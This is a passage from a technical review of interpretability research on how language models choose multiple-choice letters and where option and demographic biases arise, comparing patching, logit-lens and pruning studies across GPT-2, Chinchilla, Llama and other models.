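The θ are the angles between the set of directions the earlier head writes to and the set the later head reads from. Each set has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. PK is 64 if the sets are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal, and two random sets would score about 64² / 768 = 5.3. If L8H1 and the queries of L10H8 scored well above 5.3, it would mean that the first head could influence where the second one attends. The measure uses only the weights, so it wouldn't show that this happens on multiple-choice prompts.

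The connection from L8H1 to neuron 9,1853 would be worth testing directly, because the neuron is in the next layer and Li and Gao detected this neuron on every prompt they searched. A researcher could replace L8H1's output at the final colon with its average over ordinary text and record the neuron's activation. If the activation fell, that would mean the head helps activate the neuron. If it stayed the same, the two would be promoting A independently.

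## How models that can answer carry the chosen letter

Li and Gao looked for components that favour a wrong letter. Finding the components behind a right letter requires a model that can answer multiple-choice questions. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, made an early and detailed study of such components in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 47 times as many as GPT-2 XL.

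### A skill that the smaller Chinchillas lacked

Lieberum and colleagues compared three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, with five solved examples before each question. They scored the models by option letter and by option text.

| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The 7B model beat that only when it was scored by answer text rather than by letter, so it seems to encode some correct answers that it can't turn into letters.

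A second test needed no knowledge. The prompt asked which of four options corresponds to a word fragment such as "concent", and one option repeated the fragment exactly. Only the 70B model beat chance. The average loss of the smaller models (the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct letter) was the same as for a model that gives each letter 25%:

−ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

The smaller Chinchillas couldn't pick the right option, but they didn't default to A either. If the correct letters were evenly distributed, a model with a strong fixed preference for A would have a higher loss than they did. For example, a model that gave A a probability of 70% and each other letter 10% would have a loss of about 1.82. Failing to connect an option's text with its letter therefore doesn't by itself produce anchored bias, so something else must favour A in GPT-2.

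The prompt format might be part of the explanation. In Chinchilla's prompts, the letters appear as "(A)", "(B)" and so on, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (". Lieberum and colleagues chose this ending to stop the model from spreading its prediction over several forms of the same letter. The bracket also makes the English article "A" a less natural continuation. All four letters follow an opening bracket in the list, whereas in Li and Gao's prompts only A follows a colon. A head that copies whatever followed earlier brackets would therefore give A no advantage.

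### Forty-five components

To find the components that produce the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU topics on which the 70B model does well, without solved examples. For a component with output f, they computed its direct contribution to the logits as

f W_U / RMS(r)

where r is the final residual stream and RMS, the root mean square of its entries, is what Chinchilla uses for normalisation. From the contribution to the correct letter, they subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D, so a component that raises all four letters equally scores zero. Because all components share the same divisor, their contributions can be added, unlike the scores from Li and Gao's printed formula.

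Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of all positive contributions. Li and Gao included a much larger share of each GPT-2 model's heads in their diagrams, but they selected heads by a different criterion.

Lieberum and colleagues then tested the 45 components together. They ran Chinchilla on one question but replaced these components' outputs with those from a second question, which had its own correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy and loss on the second question, so these components carry most of the information about which letter to output.

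Patching the components one at a time gave less clear results. The two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later layers weakened a signal that was too strong. On prompts where B was correct, nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect, which Lieberum and colleagues couldn't explain.

### Heads that find the correct letter

The researchers grouped the heads by where they attend from the final position. They weighted the attention to each position by the length of the value vector there, so that positions from which a head copies little would count for little.

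| Group | Main target of attention |
|---|---|
| Correct-letter heads | The letter of the correct option |
| Single-letter heads | One particular letter, whichever option is correct |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The boundaries aren't sharp, and the amplification heads' role in strengthening information that is already present is a hypothesis.

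Chinchilla answers well even though it contains single-letter heads, which each favour a fixed letter. Most of the 13 MLP layers are also specialised, contributing strongly when one or two particular letters are correct and little, or even harmfully, when the others are. If GPT-2's heads that favour A are single-letter heads, their presence alone doesn't explain its errors. Chinchilla also has heads whose attention changes with the correct option, but nobody has shown that GPT-2 does.

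Since each letter comes before its option text, the information that option B is right has to reach a correct-letter head from somewhere other than the letter B. On the three-books question, the proposed mechanism would work like this:

1. At each letter's position, MLP layers strengthen the information about which letter it is. They do this in the same way whichever option is correct.
2. At the final position, heads called content gatherers attend to the last tokens of the text about the black book and copy information from there.
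3. This information changes the queries of the correct-letter heads, which then attend to "B".
4. The correct-letter heads copy "B" to the output, and the amplification heads may strengthen it further.

The most important content gatherer, L24H18, contributes little directly to the letters, but patching it has a large total effect. Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to show that its output strongly affects how much attention the correct-letter heads give to the right letter. Li and Gao searched for heads that directly favour A, so they would have missed any content gatherer in GPT-2.

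The evidence for the early steps is weaker. Lieberum and colleagues don't know how the content gatherers identify the right text. They also note that a letter's position can hold some information about the options before it. At the letter C, for example, the network has already processed options A and B and may have stored whether either was right. L30H45 may use this kind of information as a shortcut.

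### Three dimensions are enough for four letters

To find out what the correct-letter heads match, Lieberum and colleagues collected their queries at the final position and their keys at the four letters on 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average and a deviation that varies between prompts or letters. With averages q₀ and k₀ and deviations q₁ and k₁, the match between a query and a key is

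q · k = q₀ · k₀ + q₁ · k₀ + q₀ · k₁ + q₁ · k₁

Only the last term had much information about which letter was correct. The researchers then looked for the directions in which the deviations varied most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in queries and keys, and three captured 80–90% of the variation in the heads' value vectors. Computing the attention from three dimensions instead of the head's full 128 made no difference to the loss.

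Three dimensions are enough to keep four letters equally far apart, because four points can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. In L40H62, the correct-letter head with the largest direct contribution, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters in roughly this shape. The queries for each correct letter point towards the matching cluster, though they are less clearly separated than the keys.

Suppose the keys are as follows and the query for the correct letter B is (1, −1, −1), the same as B's key.

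| Letter | Key | Match with the query |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |
| B | (1, −1, −1) | 3 |
| C | (−1, 1, −1) | −1 |
| D | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 |

If the head attends only to these four letters and we leave out the scaling factor, the softmax gives B about 95% of the attention. If we halve the lengths of the query and all the keys without changing their directions, the matches become 0.75 for B and −0.25 for the others, and B gets only about 48%.

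Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that the head would select the second item by its position rather than by the letter B. They tested this by changing the prompts and computing the attention from the dimensions they had found with A, B, C and D. Removing the introductory sentence or replacing line breaks with full stops or semicolons made little difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three dimensions still recovered one third to half of the loss.

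The "Nth item" account is therefore partly right, but some of what the heads match is specific to A, B, C and D. With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, so they distinguished the options less sharply. The labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave even worse results, but Chinchilla did badly on that version anyway, and its correct-letter heads barely attended to the numbers.

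Chinchilla's results suggest that changing the labels in GPT-2's prompts may not cleanly separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first item, since one head can use both a label's letter and its position. If GPT-2's preference for the first label fell by half when the labels became O, E and B, the cause could be two separate mechanisms, or one mechanism that works less well with unfamiliar labels.

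### The layer where the letter is settled

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* extends this work to three smaller models with public weights: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Qwen is the most useful comparison with GPT-2 because it has about as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues built a colour-copying task to separate the skill of choosing a letter from knowledge. A prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists yellow among four options. Every model they tested could output the word "yellow" when there were no options, so a wrong letter must come from the multiple-choice format. They put the correct answer in each of the four positions and used three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). A model that always gives the same letter scores 25%. Many models scored close to 100%, though they did far worse on MMLU and on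 HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

For the patching experiment, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in the place of the correct text. If yellow is option A in one prompt and B in the other, the experiment runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the version where B is correct and store the residual stream at the final position after every layer.
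2. Run it on the version where A is correct, replacing the residual stream at the final position after one layer with the stored one.
3. Record the scores of A, B, C and D, and repeat for every layer.

If the answer stays A after the patch, either the information about the choice hasn't reached the final position by that layer, or later layers overwrite it. If the answer changes to B, the final position already carries the chosen letter. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the answer changed at layer 24. Patching layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag. Patching the heads separately showed that a single head accounted for the effect at layer 24.

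The chosen letter did not appear immediately in the logit lens, and its score rose most at layers 26 and 29. Attention heads produced the differences between the letters' scores, while the MLP layers raised all four scores about equally. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably to any letter's score.

These results are compatible with Li and Gao's view that the MLP layers matter more than the heads in GPT-2. Li and Gao explain a constant bias towards A, which needs no information from the options, while these results concern how models favour whichever letter is correct, which requires that information.

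With three solved examples, Olmo gave nearly all the probability to the letter it chose. Without examples, it gave that letter less, though it chose among the four letters with similar accuracy. So a low total probability for the letters, like GPT-2 Small's on the three-books question, doesn't by itself show that a model can't choose between them.

Qwen had a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20, which Wiegreffe and colleagues think may come from how common the token is in text. From layer 22 on, it treated the four letters much more alike. These averages include only questions Qwen answered correctly, so they show that a model can favour A partway through and still give another letter, but not how often the early preference causes errors. In GPT-2, by contrast, the late correction was too small to overcome the preference for A on the prompts Li and Gao searched.

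### Unusual letters take longer

When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen still gave some probability to A, B, C and D at first. Olmo switched to the right label at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. The same happened with a second set of random letters but not with the numbers 1 to 4, perhaps because numbered lists are common.

A possible explanation comes from another patching experiment, in which the researchers kept the correct text in the same position and changed only the labels, from letters to numbers. The change took effect at layer 29 instead of layer 24. The researchers suggest that layer 24 encodes the correct option's position and layer 29 encodes its symbol. This would fit Chinchilla's "Nth item" dimensions, though the two studies used different models and methods.

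If GPT-2 is also biased toward the usual labels, it might answer "A" to a prompt whose options are P, Q and R. This could reflect a preference for the letter A, or the model may have selected the first option without fully converting that selection into the label P. The logit lens could help distinguish the two. A rise in P's logit at the last layers, even one too small to overtake A, would suggest an unfinished conversion.

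The researchers also followed Olmo's base model through training. Its accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of about 652,000. The gap between the right letter and the others was small at first and kept growing.

### Reading the end of an option

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports heads that choose an option without attending to its letter. The study used four-option factual questions and models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. In one version of each prompt, a passage before the options argues for a wrong answer. Llama 3 8B answered 46.65% of these persuasive prompts incorrectly, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the passage.

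For the patching experiment, they kept cases in which the passage had clearly changed the answer to the one it argued for. They ran the persuasive prompt and replaced one component's output with its output from the neutral prompt. The component's score is the average of

p(correct, after patching) − p(correct, before patching)

In Llama, patching head L17H24 raised the probability of the correct letter by 47.28 percentage points, while patching the next best head raised it by 12.00. Restoring only where L17H24 attends, without changing the vectors it reads, raised the probability by 42.10 points, so nearly 90% of the head's effect comes from a change in where it attends. Sun and colleagues call L17H24 and the corresponding heads in the other models decision heads.

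These heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option. The three-books question, which puts each option on its own line, shows how this differs from attending to a letter.

| | Correct-letter head | Decision head |
|---|---|---|
| Attends from the final position to | The letter B | The line break after the text about the black book |
| Text the network has read at that position | The question, option A and the letter B | All of that, plus the text of option B |
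| Copies | The identity of the token "B" | A code for "option B" stored at the line break |

A patching experiment could distinguish the two kinds of head. Just before the head's layer, a researcher would replace the vector at the letter B with the one from the letter C. A correct-letter head that attends to this position should then push the output towards C, while a decision head should be almost unaffected because it attends to the line break.

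The vectors at the ends of the options already form four groups, one for each option, and a decision head copies this difference into its output. The output again forms a tetrahedron, and three dimensions account for 84.54% of its variation in Llama. When persuasion succeeds, the output moves from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option that the passage favours.

Sun and colleagues also found that one number at the end of each option largely determines which option the head attends to. They approximated the match between the final position and an option's end by a product of three factors:

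match = (strength of the query) × (fixed constant) × (score at the option's end)

The first two factors are the same for every option, so the option with the highest score gets the most attention. Changing the keys along the corresponding direction made all four models choose the selected option more often. Heads in earlier layers, which attend to keywords in the persuasive passage, influence these scores.

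The decision heads do not respond only to a name repeated in the passage. When the researchers replaced the names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the same heads still had the largest effects. Most of them also affected the answer when new information justified changing it. In that test, the researchers gave the model a question without enough information to answer it, then a version with the missing facts. Copying L17H24's output from the second run into the first produced the newly supported answer in 44.6% of 500 pairs. The figure was 47.4% for Gemma's decision head and 40.4% for OLMo's, but only 6.0% and 1.4% for Qwen's two.

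Sun and colleagues consider decision heads more similar to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads, because decision heads and content gatherers both attend to the end of an option's text. The models may divide the work differently among their heads, or the two studies may have picked out different parts of a similar process. The researchers who studied Chinchilla started from heads that write directly to the output, whereas Sun and colleagues measured total effects, which include everything a head causes in later layers.

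### When the question comes last

A score at the end of an option can show that the option is correct only if the network already has the information needed to judge it. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives the example of a question about which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors. At the end of the first option, the network can't determine whether that hand wins, because it hasn't processed the second option yet.

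The author tested Llama 3 models on prompts in which the question came after all the options. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual one. Nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer in both orders, and the strongest ones had the same ranking. Some of these heads attend to the correct letter, and some attend to the line break after the correct option.

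When the question comes last, the information that selects an option must come from the question or the final position. This doesn't refute Sun and colleagues' account, because in their prompts the question and the persuasive passage came before the options. The post's author also acknowledges that the same heads could receive their information by different routes in the two orders, and a list of direct contributions wouldn't show that difference.

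GPT-2 could use either source of information, so a search for the missing step has to include both. On the three-books question, a researcher would look at the end of each option text and in the queries at the final colon for signs of the black book's position.

### Stable circuits that aren't specific

The studies so far tested heads mainly on multiple-choice prompts, so the same heads may also be used in other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this possibility in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including the colour task, two sets of ARC science questions, addition and the indirect object task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how strongly every attention head and MLP layer affects the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in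 at least half of its prompts' circuits.

Consistency here is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over the prompts. The median over all models and tasks was 88.6% with one method of estimating effects and 78.4% with another. So most of the important heads and MLP layers are the same from one prompt to the next.

To measure specificity, they deleted a task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other tasks:

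specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with the first method and 5.4 with the second. Deleting the circuit for addition, for example, could harm multiple-choice answering almost as much as deleting the multiple-choice circuit. The circuits for different tasks shared many MLP layers, which may be needed for nearly everything the model does.

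For single neurons, by contrast, deleting a task's own neurons harmed that task far more than deleting another task's neurons did. But the neurons that recurred in at least half the prompts made up only about 4% of an average prompt's circuit. The colour task had higher neuron consistency than most of the others.

Neither result directly measures how specific GPT-2's proposed circuit is, but they show what a test would need. Deleting all the components in one of Li and Gao's diagrams, including the MLP layers, would disable the model on any task. Deleting only the 44 heads in GPT-2 Small's diagram and finding fewer answers of A wouldn't be enough to show that those heads are specific to anchored bias. The test would also need to delete the same heads while GPT-2 completes ordinary sentences about Mary and John. If GPT-2 then stopped finding the right name too, the heads would be important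 for more than anchored bias.

The same control would help with neuron 9,1853, which recurred on every prompt in Li and Gao's search. An average consistency of 4% doesn't rule out a few such neurons, but they may matter for other tasks too.

The circuit researchers find also depends on their method. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A difference between a GPT-2 circuit and a Llama circuit could therefore come entirely from how researchers searched for them.

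### Which steps GPT-2 seems to lack

GPT-2 may already have part of the last step, bringing a letter to the final position. On the indirect object prompts, moving L18H12's attention from A to B usually made GPT-2 Medium answer B. We would expect this if the head, like a correct-letter head, copies the letter it attends to.

The gap is therefore more likely to be in selecting an option and linking it to its letter. In Chinchilla, a correct-letter head gets a query that changes with the correct option. Li and Gao's results show no sign of such a query in GPT-2, but Li and Gao didn't look for the heads that would supply it. GPT-2 might identify the correct option's text but fail to pass that information on, or it might never identify the text. Even with a working query, GPT-2 Small might not produce the correct letter, because on the three-books question it also ranked words such as "The" above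 that letter.

The models differ too much for a direct comparison. Chinchilla is far larger than any GPT-2 model, and the newer models were trained differently, many of them to follow instructions. Size alone can't explain which models can do the task, because Qwen 2.5 can do it with about as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. But Qwen differs from GPT-2 XL in both training and architecture, so its success doesn't show which of them matters. The studies of Chinchilla and the newer models also used mostly questions that the models could answer correctly, while Li and Gao kept only GPT-2's wrong answers.

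A fairer comparison would give GPT-2 XL and Qwen the same colour-copying prompts, with and without solved examples, and measure both models in the same way. It would also include a version with Chinchilla's brackets. If GPT-2 XL spread its probability evenly over the letters with the brackets, as the smaller Chinchillas seem to do, much of its preference for A would come from the colon or from the use of "A" as an article. If A still received much more probability than the other letters, a preference for the label or for the first option would be more likely.

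## Other attempts to locate a bias inside a network

Li and Gao looked for the source of one bias in one model family. Other researchers have looked for the sources of other biases in newer models, and they often conclude that a small part of the network is responsible. But "Where does the bias arise?" can mean four things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it for GPT-2's preference for A |
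|---|---|
| Where can a researcher read the bias? | A place in the network where the vectors already favour A |
| Where does an intervention change it? | A component that makes A more or less frequent when someone alters it |
| Where does the network first compute it? | The earliest component that favours A without getting this from another component |
| Which training data produced it? | Models trained on different text that differ in how often they answer A |

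A successful edit shows that the edited part can influence the bias, but not that the bias begins there. Suppose a head in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small responded to the colon after "Answer", and neuron 9,1853 turned its signal into a push towards " A". The logit lens would show the preference from layer 9 on, although it began in layer 3. An intervention in either layer could remove it. Subtracting ten from the final logit of " A" would also stop almost every answer of A, whatever had caused it.

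### Pruning the output matrix

In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of option preferences in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Bloomz 7B. On ARC-Challenge, Llama chose D too often and Bloomz chose A too often, and both did so more strongly among their wrong answers.

The researchers ran the same question with its options in different orders and sorted the runs into right and wrong ones. For each layer and token position, they computed

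b = average vector in the wrong runs − average vector in the right runs

and averaged the result over 32 questions. This bias vector was longest in the final layers, so they looked for the bias there.

We would expect to detect the bias in the final layers even if it began much earlier. Suppose the model answers a four-option question in all 24 orders. It is right in all six orders where the correct text is option D and in nine of the other eighteen, and it answers D whenever it is wrong. It then answers D in all nine wrong runs, but in only six of the fifteen right ones. The last layers encode the letter that the model is about to output, so b points towards D there.

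This method would also miss a constant bias. If a model answers A in every order, the push towards A is present in both the right and wrong runs, so the subtraction cancels it. Choi and colleagues would have excluded such a question anyway, because they required at least as many right runs as wrong ones, and always answering A gives six right runs and eighteen wrong ones. Their rule would exclude nearly all four-option questions for GPT-2 Large.

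They then used b to decide which parts of the output matrix W to delete. Each entry i of the final vector has its own row in W, with one weight for every token j in the vocabulary. The score of a row is

s(i) = Σ over j of b(i) W(i, j)

Choi and colleagues set the 32 highest-scoring rows to zero in Llama and Mistral, and 128 in Bloomz. They say this pruning removes 0.002% of the model's weights, but 32 rows of Llama 3's output matrix contain about 4.1 million weights, or 0.05% of the total.

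The score adds up the weights for the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, so the option letters hardly affect it. A row that raises every logit equally can score very high, though it changes no probabilities. Raising the logit for D and lowering the logit for A by the same amount adds nothing to a row's score. Setting 32 random rows to zero would show whether it matters which rows are pruned.

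The table gives the accuracy on ARC-Challenge, with a measure of bias in brackets.

| Model | Unchanged | Pruned | Extra option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 52.3% (0.494) | 56.7% (0.302) | 60.7% (0.231) | 65.3% (0.124) |
| Bloomz | 43.9% (0.283) | 46.8% (0.191) | 48.9% (0.147) | 48.8% (0.088) |
| Mistral | 67.4% (0.040) | 67.2% (0.040) | 69.8% (0.019) | 69.5% (0.019) |

The measure compares p(i), the share of questions whose correct letter is i, with q(i), the share of questions that the model answers with i:

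CKLD = Σ over i of p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) )

The KL divergence between the distributions of correct answers and model answers is zero when the two match. It is 0.43, using natural logarithms, if the four letters are correct equally often and a model answers D 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. It becomes infinite if the model never gives a letter that is sometimes correct, so it would be of little use for GPT-2 Large.

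Pruning reduced the bias in Llama and Bloomz but not in Mistral, which had little to begin with. On CommonsenseQA, a bias vector from ARC-Challenge reduced the bias measure by 36%, compared with 22% for the dataset's own vector. Choi and colleagues see this as a sign that the vector captures a general bias. Another possible reason is that the sum of each row's weights is the same for every dataset, which makes the method likely to choose similar rows each time.

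The extra option is "I don't know". The model sees it in the list, but the researchers take the most probable of the original letters as its answer. Adding the option helped Llama more than pruning did on all three datasets, and it requires no access to the network. It also raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.4% to 47.0%. Choi and colleagues added the option because the bias was stronger in wrong answers, and they thought that letting the model express uncertainty might reduce it. Llama may have improved for a simpler reason. If the new option comes last, any preference for the last place shifts from D to an option that doesn't count. The wording also matters. Using "I know the answer" as the extra option cut Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, from 46.4% to 9.7%.

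This study shows where the bias can be read and that changing the output matrix reduces it in two models. It doesn't look for the first component that favours a letter. Choi and colleagues mention that people tend to choose the first option in written surveys and the last in spoken ones, and that models may learn such habits from human text. They didn't test this, and they list as an open question which features of the training data cause the bias.

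### When A, B, C and D become other symbols

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) changed only the option labels and kept the questions and option texts the same. These are some of their accuracies on RACE-Middle, a reading comprehension test.

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.93% | 26.04% | 39.13% | 49.51% |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.84% | 80.08% | 82.87% | 84.54% |
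| Llama 3 8B | 78.48% | 65.67% | 76.74% | 77.02% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.36% | 54.46% | 79.32% | 79.04% |

They call this dependence option symbol bias. It differs from the token bias that Zheng and colleagues measured, which is a preference for particular letters within one set of labels. A model could do worse with Roman numerals and still choose each option equally often. But the two biases may have a common cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may mistake "i" for the pronoun "I", and that it could also mistake "A" for the article if it hadn't seen so many questions with the labels A to D. GPT-2 was trained on much less text than these models, so it may not have seen enough of these questions to avoid this mistake.

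To find the heads involved, they used path patching. The reference prompt has one set of labels, such as A to D, and the corrupted prompt has another, such as 1 to 4. They ran the reference prompt with one head's output taken from the corrupted prompt and computed

e = (patched − reference) / (reference − corrupted)

where each term is a logit of the correct answer. If it is 10 in the reference run, 6 in the corrupted run and 9.8 after patching, then e = −0.2 / 4 = −0.05. Heads beyond −0.04 counted as key components.

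Llama 2 7B has few such heads, nearly all in layers 15 to 25. The two with the largest effects, L18H31 and L24H29, attend mainly to the option symbols. Two heads with small effects, L12H26 and L29H15, spread their attention over the text of the question and options. Yang and colleagues conclude that the key heads make the model rely too much on the symbols.

But this measure would identify some of the same heads in a model without the bias. A head that copies "B" from the first prompt has to copy "2" from the second, so patching it lowers the logit of "B" even if the model does equally well with both sets of labels. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads would probably show large effects too. The effects therefore show which heads carry the symbol, but not which ones cause the drop in accuracy.

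Changing the heads gives better evidence. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU when the researchers changed the 32 heads with the largest effects.

| Heads | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.52% | 25.51% | 37.62% | 39.06% |
| Set to zero | 34.51% | 32.54% | 38.79% | 35.97% |
| Set to their average | 33.54% | 27.87% | 37.21% | 37.57% |
| Adjusted by causal effect | 38.11% | 35.85% | 38.14% | 39.53% |

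Without the heads, the model did seven points better with Roman numerals and two points worse with letters.

For the adjustment in the last row, Yang and colleagues assume that a head's output v is the sum of a bias and an answer. If the answers cancel out over many questions, the average output v̄ contains only the bias. They estimated v̄ from 1,000 questions and replaced v with

v + α ê (v − v̄)

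where α is 20 and ê is a weight computed from the head's causal effect.

They describe the adjustment as stronger for heads with larger effects, but their formula for ê makes it nearly equal across heads. The formula applies a softmax to the effects and multiplies the result by the number of heads. If two heads have effects of 0.05 and 0.20 in size, the second adjustment is only exp(0.15) ≈ 1.16 times as strong as the first, whereas strict proportion would make it four times as strong. The weights average 1, so the method multiplies a head's deviation from v̄ by 21 on average.

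On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst labels shrank from 13.6 to 3.7 points. But the method leaves the supposed bias v̄ in place and amplifies everything else, so the gain may come from a stronger signal about the answer. Subtracting v̄ from each head's output and leaving the rest unchanged would test more directly whether v̄ causes the errors.

Yang and colleagues mainly answer one of the four questions, where an intervention changes the bias, and only for Llama 2 7B. They attribute the heads' focus on symbols to training on next-token prediction, but they didn't compare models with different training.

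### Copying heads and labels in models that see images

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found a similar dependence on labels in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested seven models with 48 prompt formats and varied the order of the options so that a preference for one position couldn't explain the differences.

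Researchers looked for heads that attend strongly to the option labels and copy one of them. For each set of labels, they measured how much more attention the top label gets than the runner-up. They chose the heads using the V*Bench dataset and also tested them on A-OKVQA.

| Labels | Margin, V*Bench | Accuracy | Margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.10% | 0.609 | 87.51% |
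| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.58% | 0.596 | 87.64% |
| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.69% | – | – |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.45% | 0.526 | 85.73% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.34% | 0.509 | 86.19% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.93 on both datasets, but it rests on only five sets of labels for one and four for the other. It also doesn't show why the two are related. Clearer attention may improve the answers, or an earlier part of the network may have chosen an option more clearly, which would increase both. The margin shows where the effect of the labels can be measured. Exchanging the attention weights, as Li and Gao meant to do, would test whether the heads cause that effect.

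One of the effects in this study begins before the first layer, in the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), even if it is easiest to see in the late attention heads. Some tokenisers merge the bracket and letter in "(A" into a single token, so the model never receives "A" on its own. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 43.4% lower on average with such formats, but Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 VL had the same merged tokens and did no worse.

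The models did better with Greek names as labels than with numbers, even though Greek names are unlikely labels for multiple-choice questions. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that how often a label appears in the training data can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is indirect, since they didn't count the labels in any training text, and alpha, beta and gamma form a familiar sequence outside multiple-choice tests.

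### Nationality and gender in GPT-2

GPT-2 also has biases unrelated to option letters. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, traced demographic and gender bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. To measure demographic bias, they had the models complete sentences such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities. They used a sentiment classifier to label the ten most likely next words as positive or negative, and took the total probability of the positive words as the score. For gender bias, they used sentences about 320 professions and counted words associated with men.

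They looked for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. The importance of an edge is

| L(edge replaced) − L(original) |

where L is the score and the replacement comes from the same sentence about Emirati people, for whom the researchers had found no bias. Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated all the values from two forward passes and one backward pass, a method called edge attribution patching.

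Chandna and colleagues conclude that both biases are "highly localized", but their results don't support this well. To lower the score by 90%, they had to remove the top 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small (about 13,000 edges) and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. Removing that many edges would probably disrupt most of what the model does. The score also falls if the model stops predicting positive words for any nationality. The experiment needs a control that removes a random 40% of the edges.

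They also report that the important edges are concentrated in a few layers: 2 to 6 in GPT-2 Small, five layers in GPT-2 Large, and 0 to 11 plus 30 and 31 in Llama 2. They say each of these layers contains more than 20% of the important edges, which is impossible for the fourteen layers listed for Llama 2. The three strongest edges for "Afghan people are so" in GPT-2 Small run from the last MLP layer to the output and from the first MLP layer to the next two. The model needs these layers for much else, including the name task, which depends on the first MLP layer.

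Which edges are important also depends on the wording. Putting "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" barely changes the meaning, but the lists of important edges for the two wordings hardly overlapped. The lists for gender overlapped much more, although one sentence was about a mistake and the other about a miracle. Part of the reason may be that the demographic bias changed. GPT-2 Small leaned positive for 92 nationalities with the first wording and 141 with the second, so the direction of its bias changed for at least 49. The strongest edges were more stable, since two of the top three were the same for both wordings.

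The list of important edges also changed after the researchers fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences. Any map of a bias may therefore hold only for one set of weights.

Finally, they replaced what the top 400 edges carry in GPT-2 Small and the top 1,000 in GPT-2 Large, and tested the models on two other tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and recognising names.

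| Sentences | Small: bias | Small: grammar | Small: names | Large: bias | Large: grammar | Large: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| Nationality, "As expected," | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Gender, mistake | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| Gender, miracle | −19.9% | −2.6% | −2.8% | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |

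In GPT-2 Small, reducing the gender bias lowered performance on the other tasks only slightly, while reducing the demographic bias lowered it by 12.6% to 22.6%. In GPT-2 Large, the same procedure removed most of the demographic bias with one wording and increased it with the other.

Other studies also find that such edits depend on context. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) reports that removing neurons or heads works best when researchers choose them for one specific context, and that there is no universal "bias neuron". Removing neurons worked better than removing heads in every approach tested, which fits Li and Gao's view that the MLP layers matter more. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) describes "us vs. them" bias much as Chandna and colleagues describe the bias they studied.

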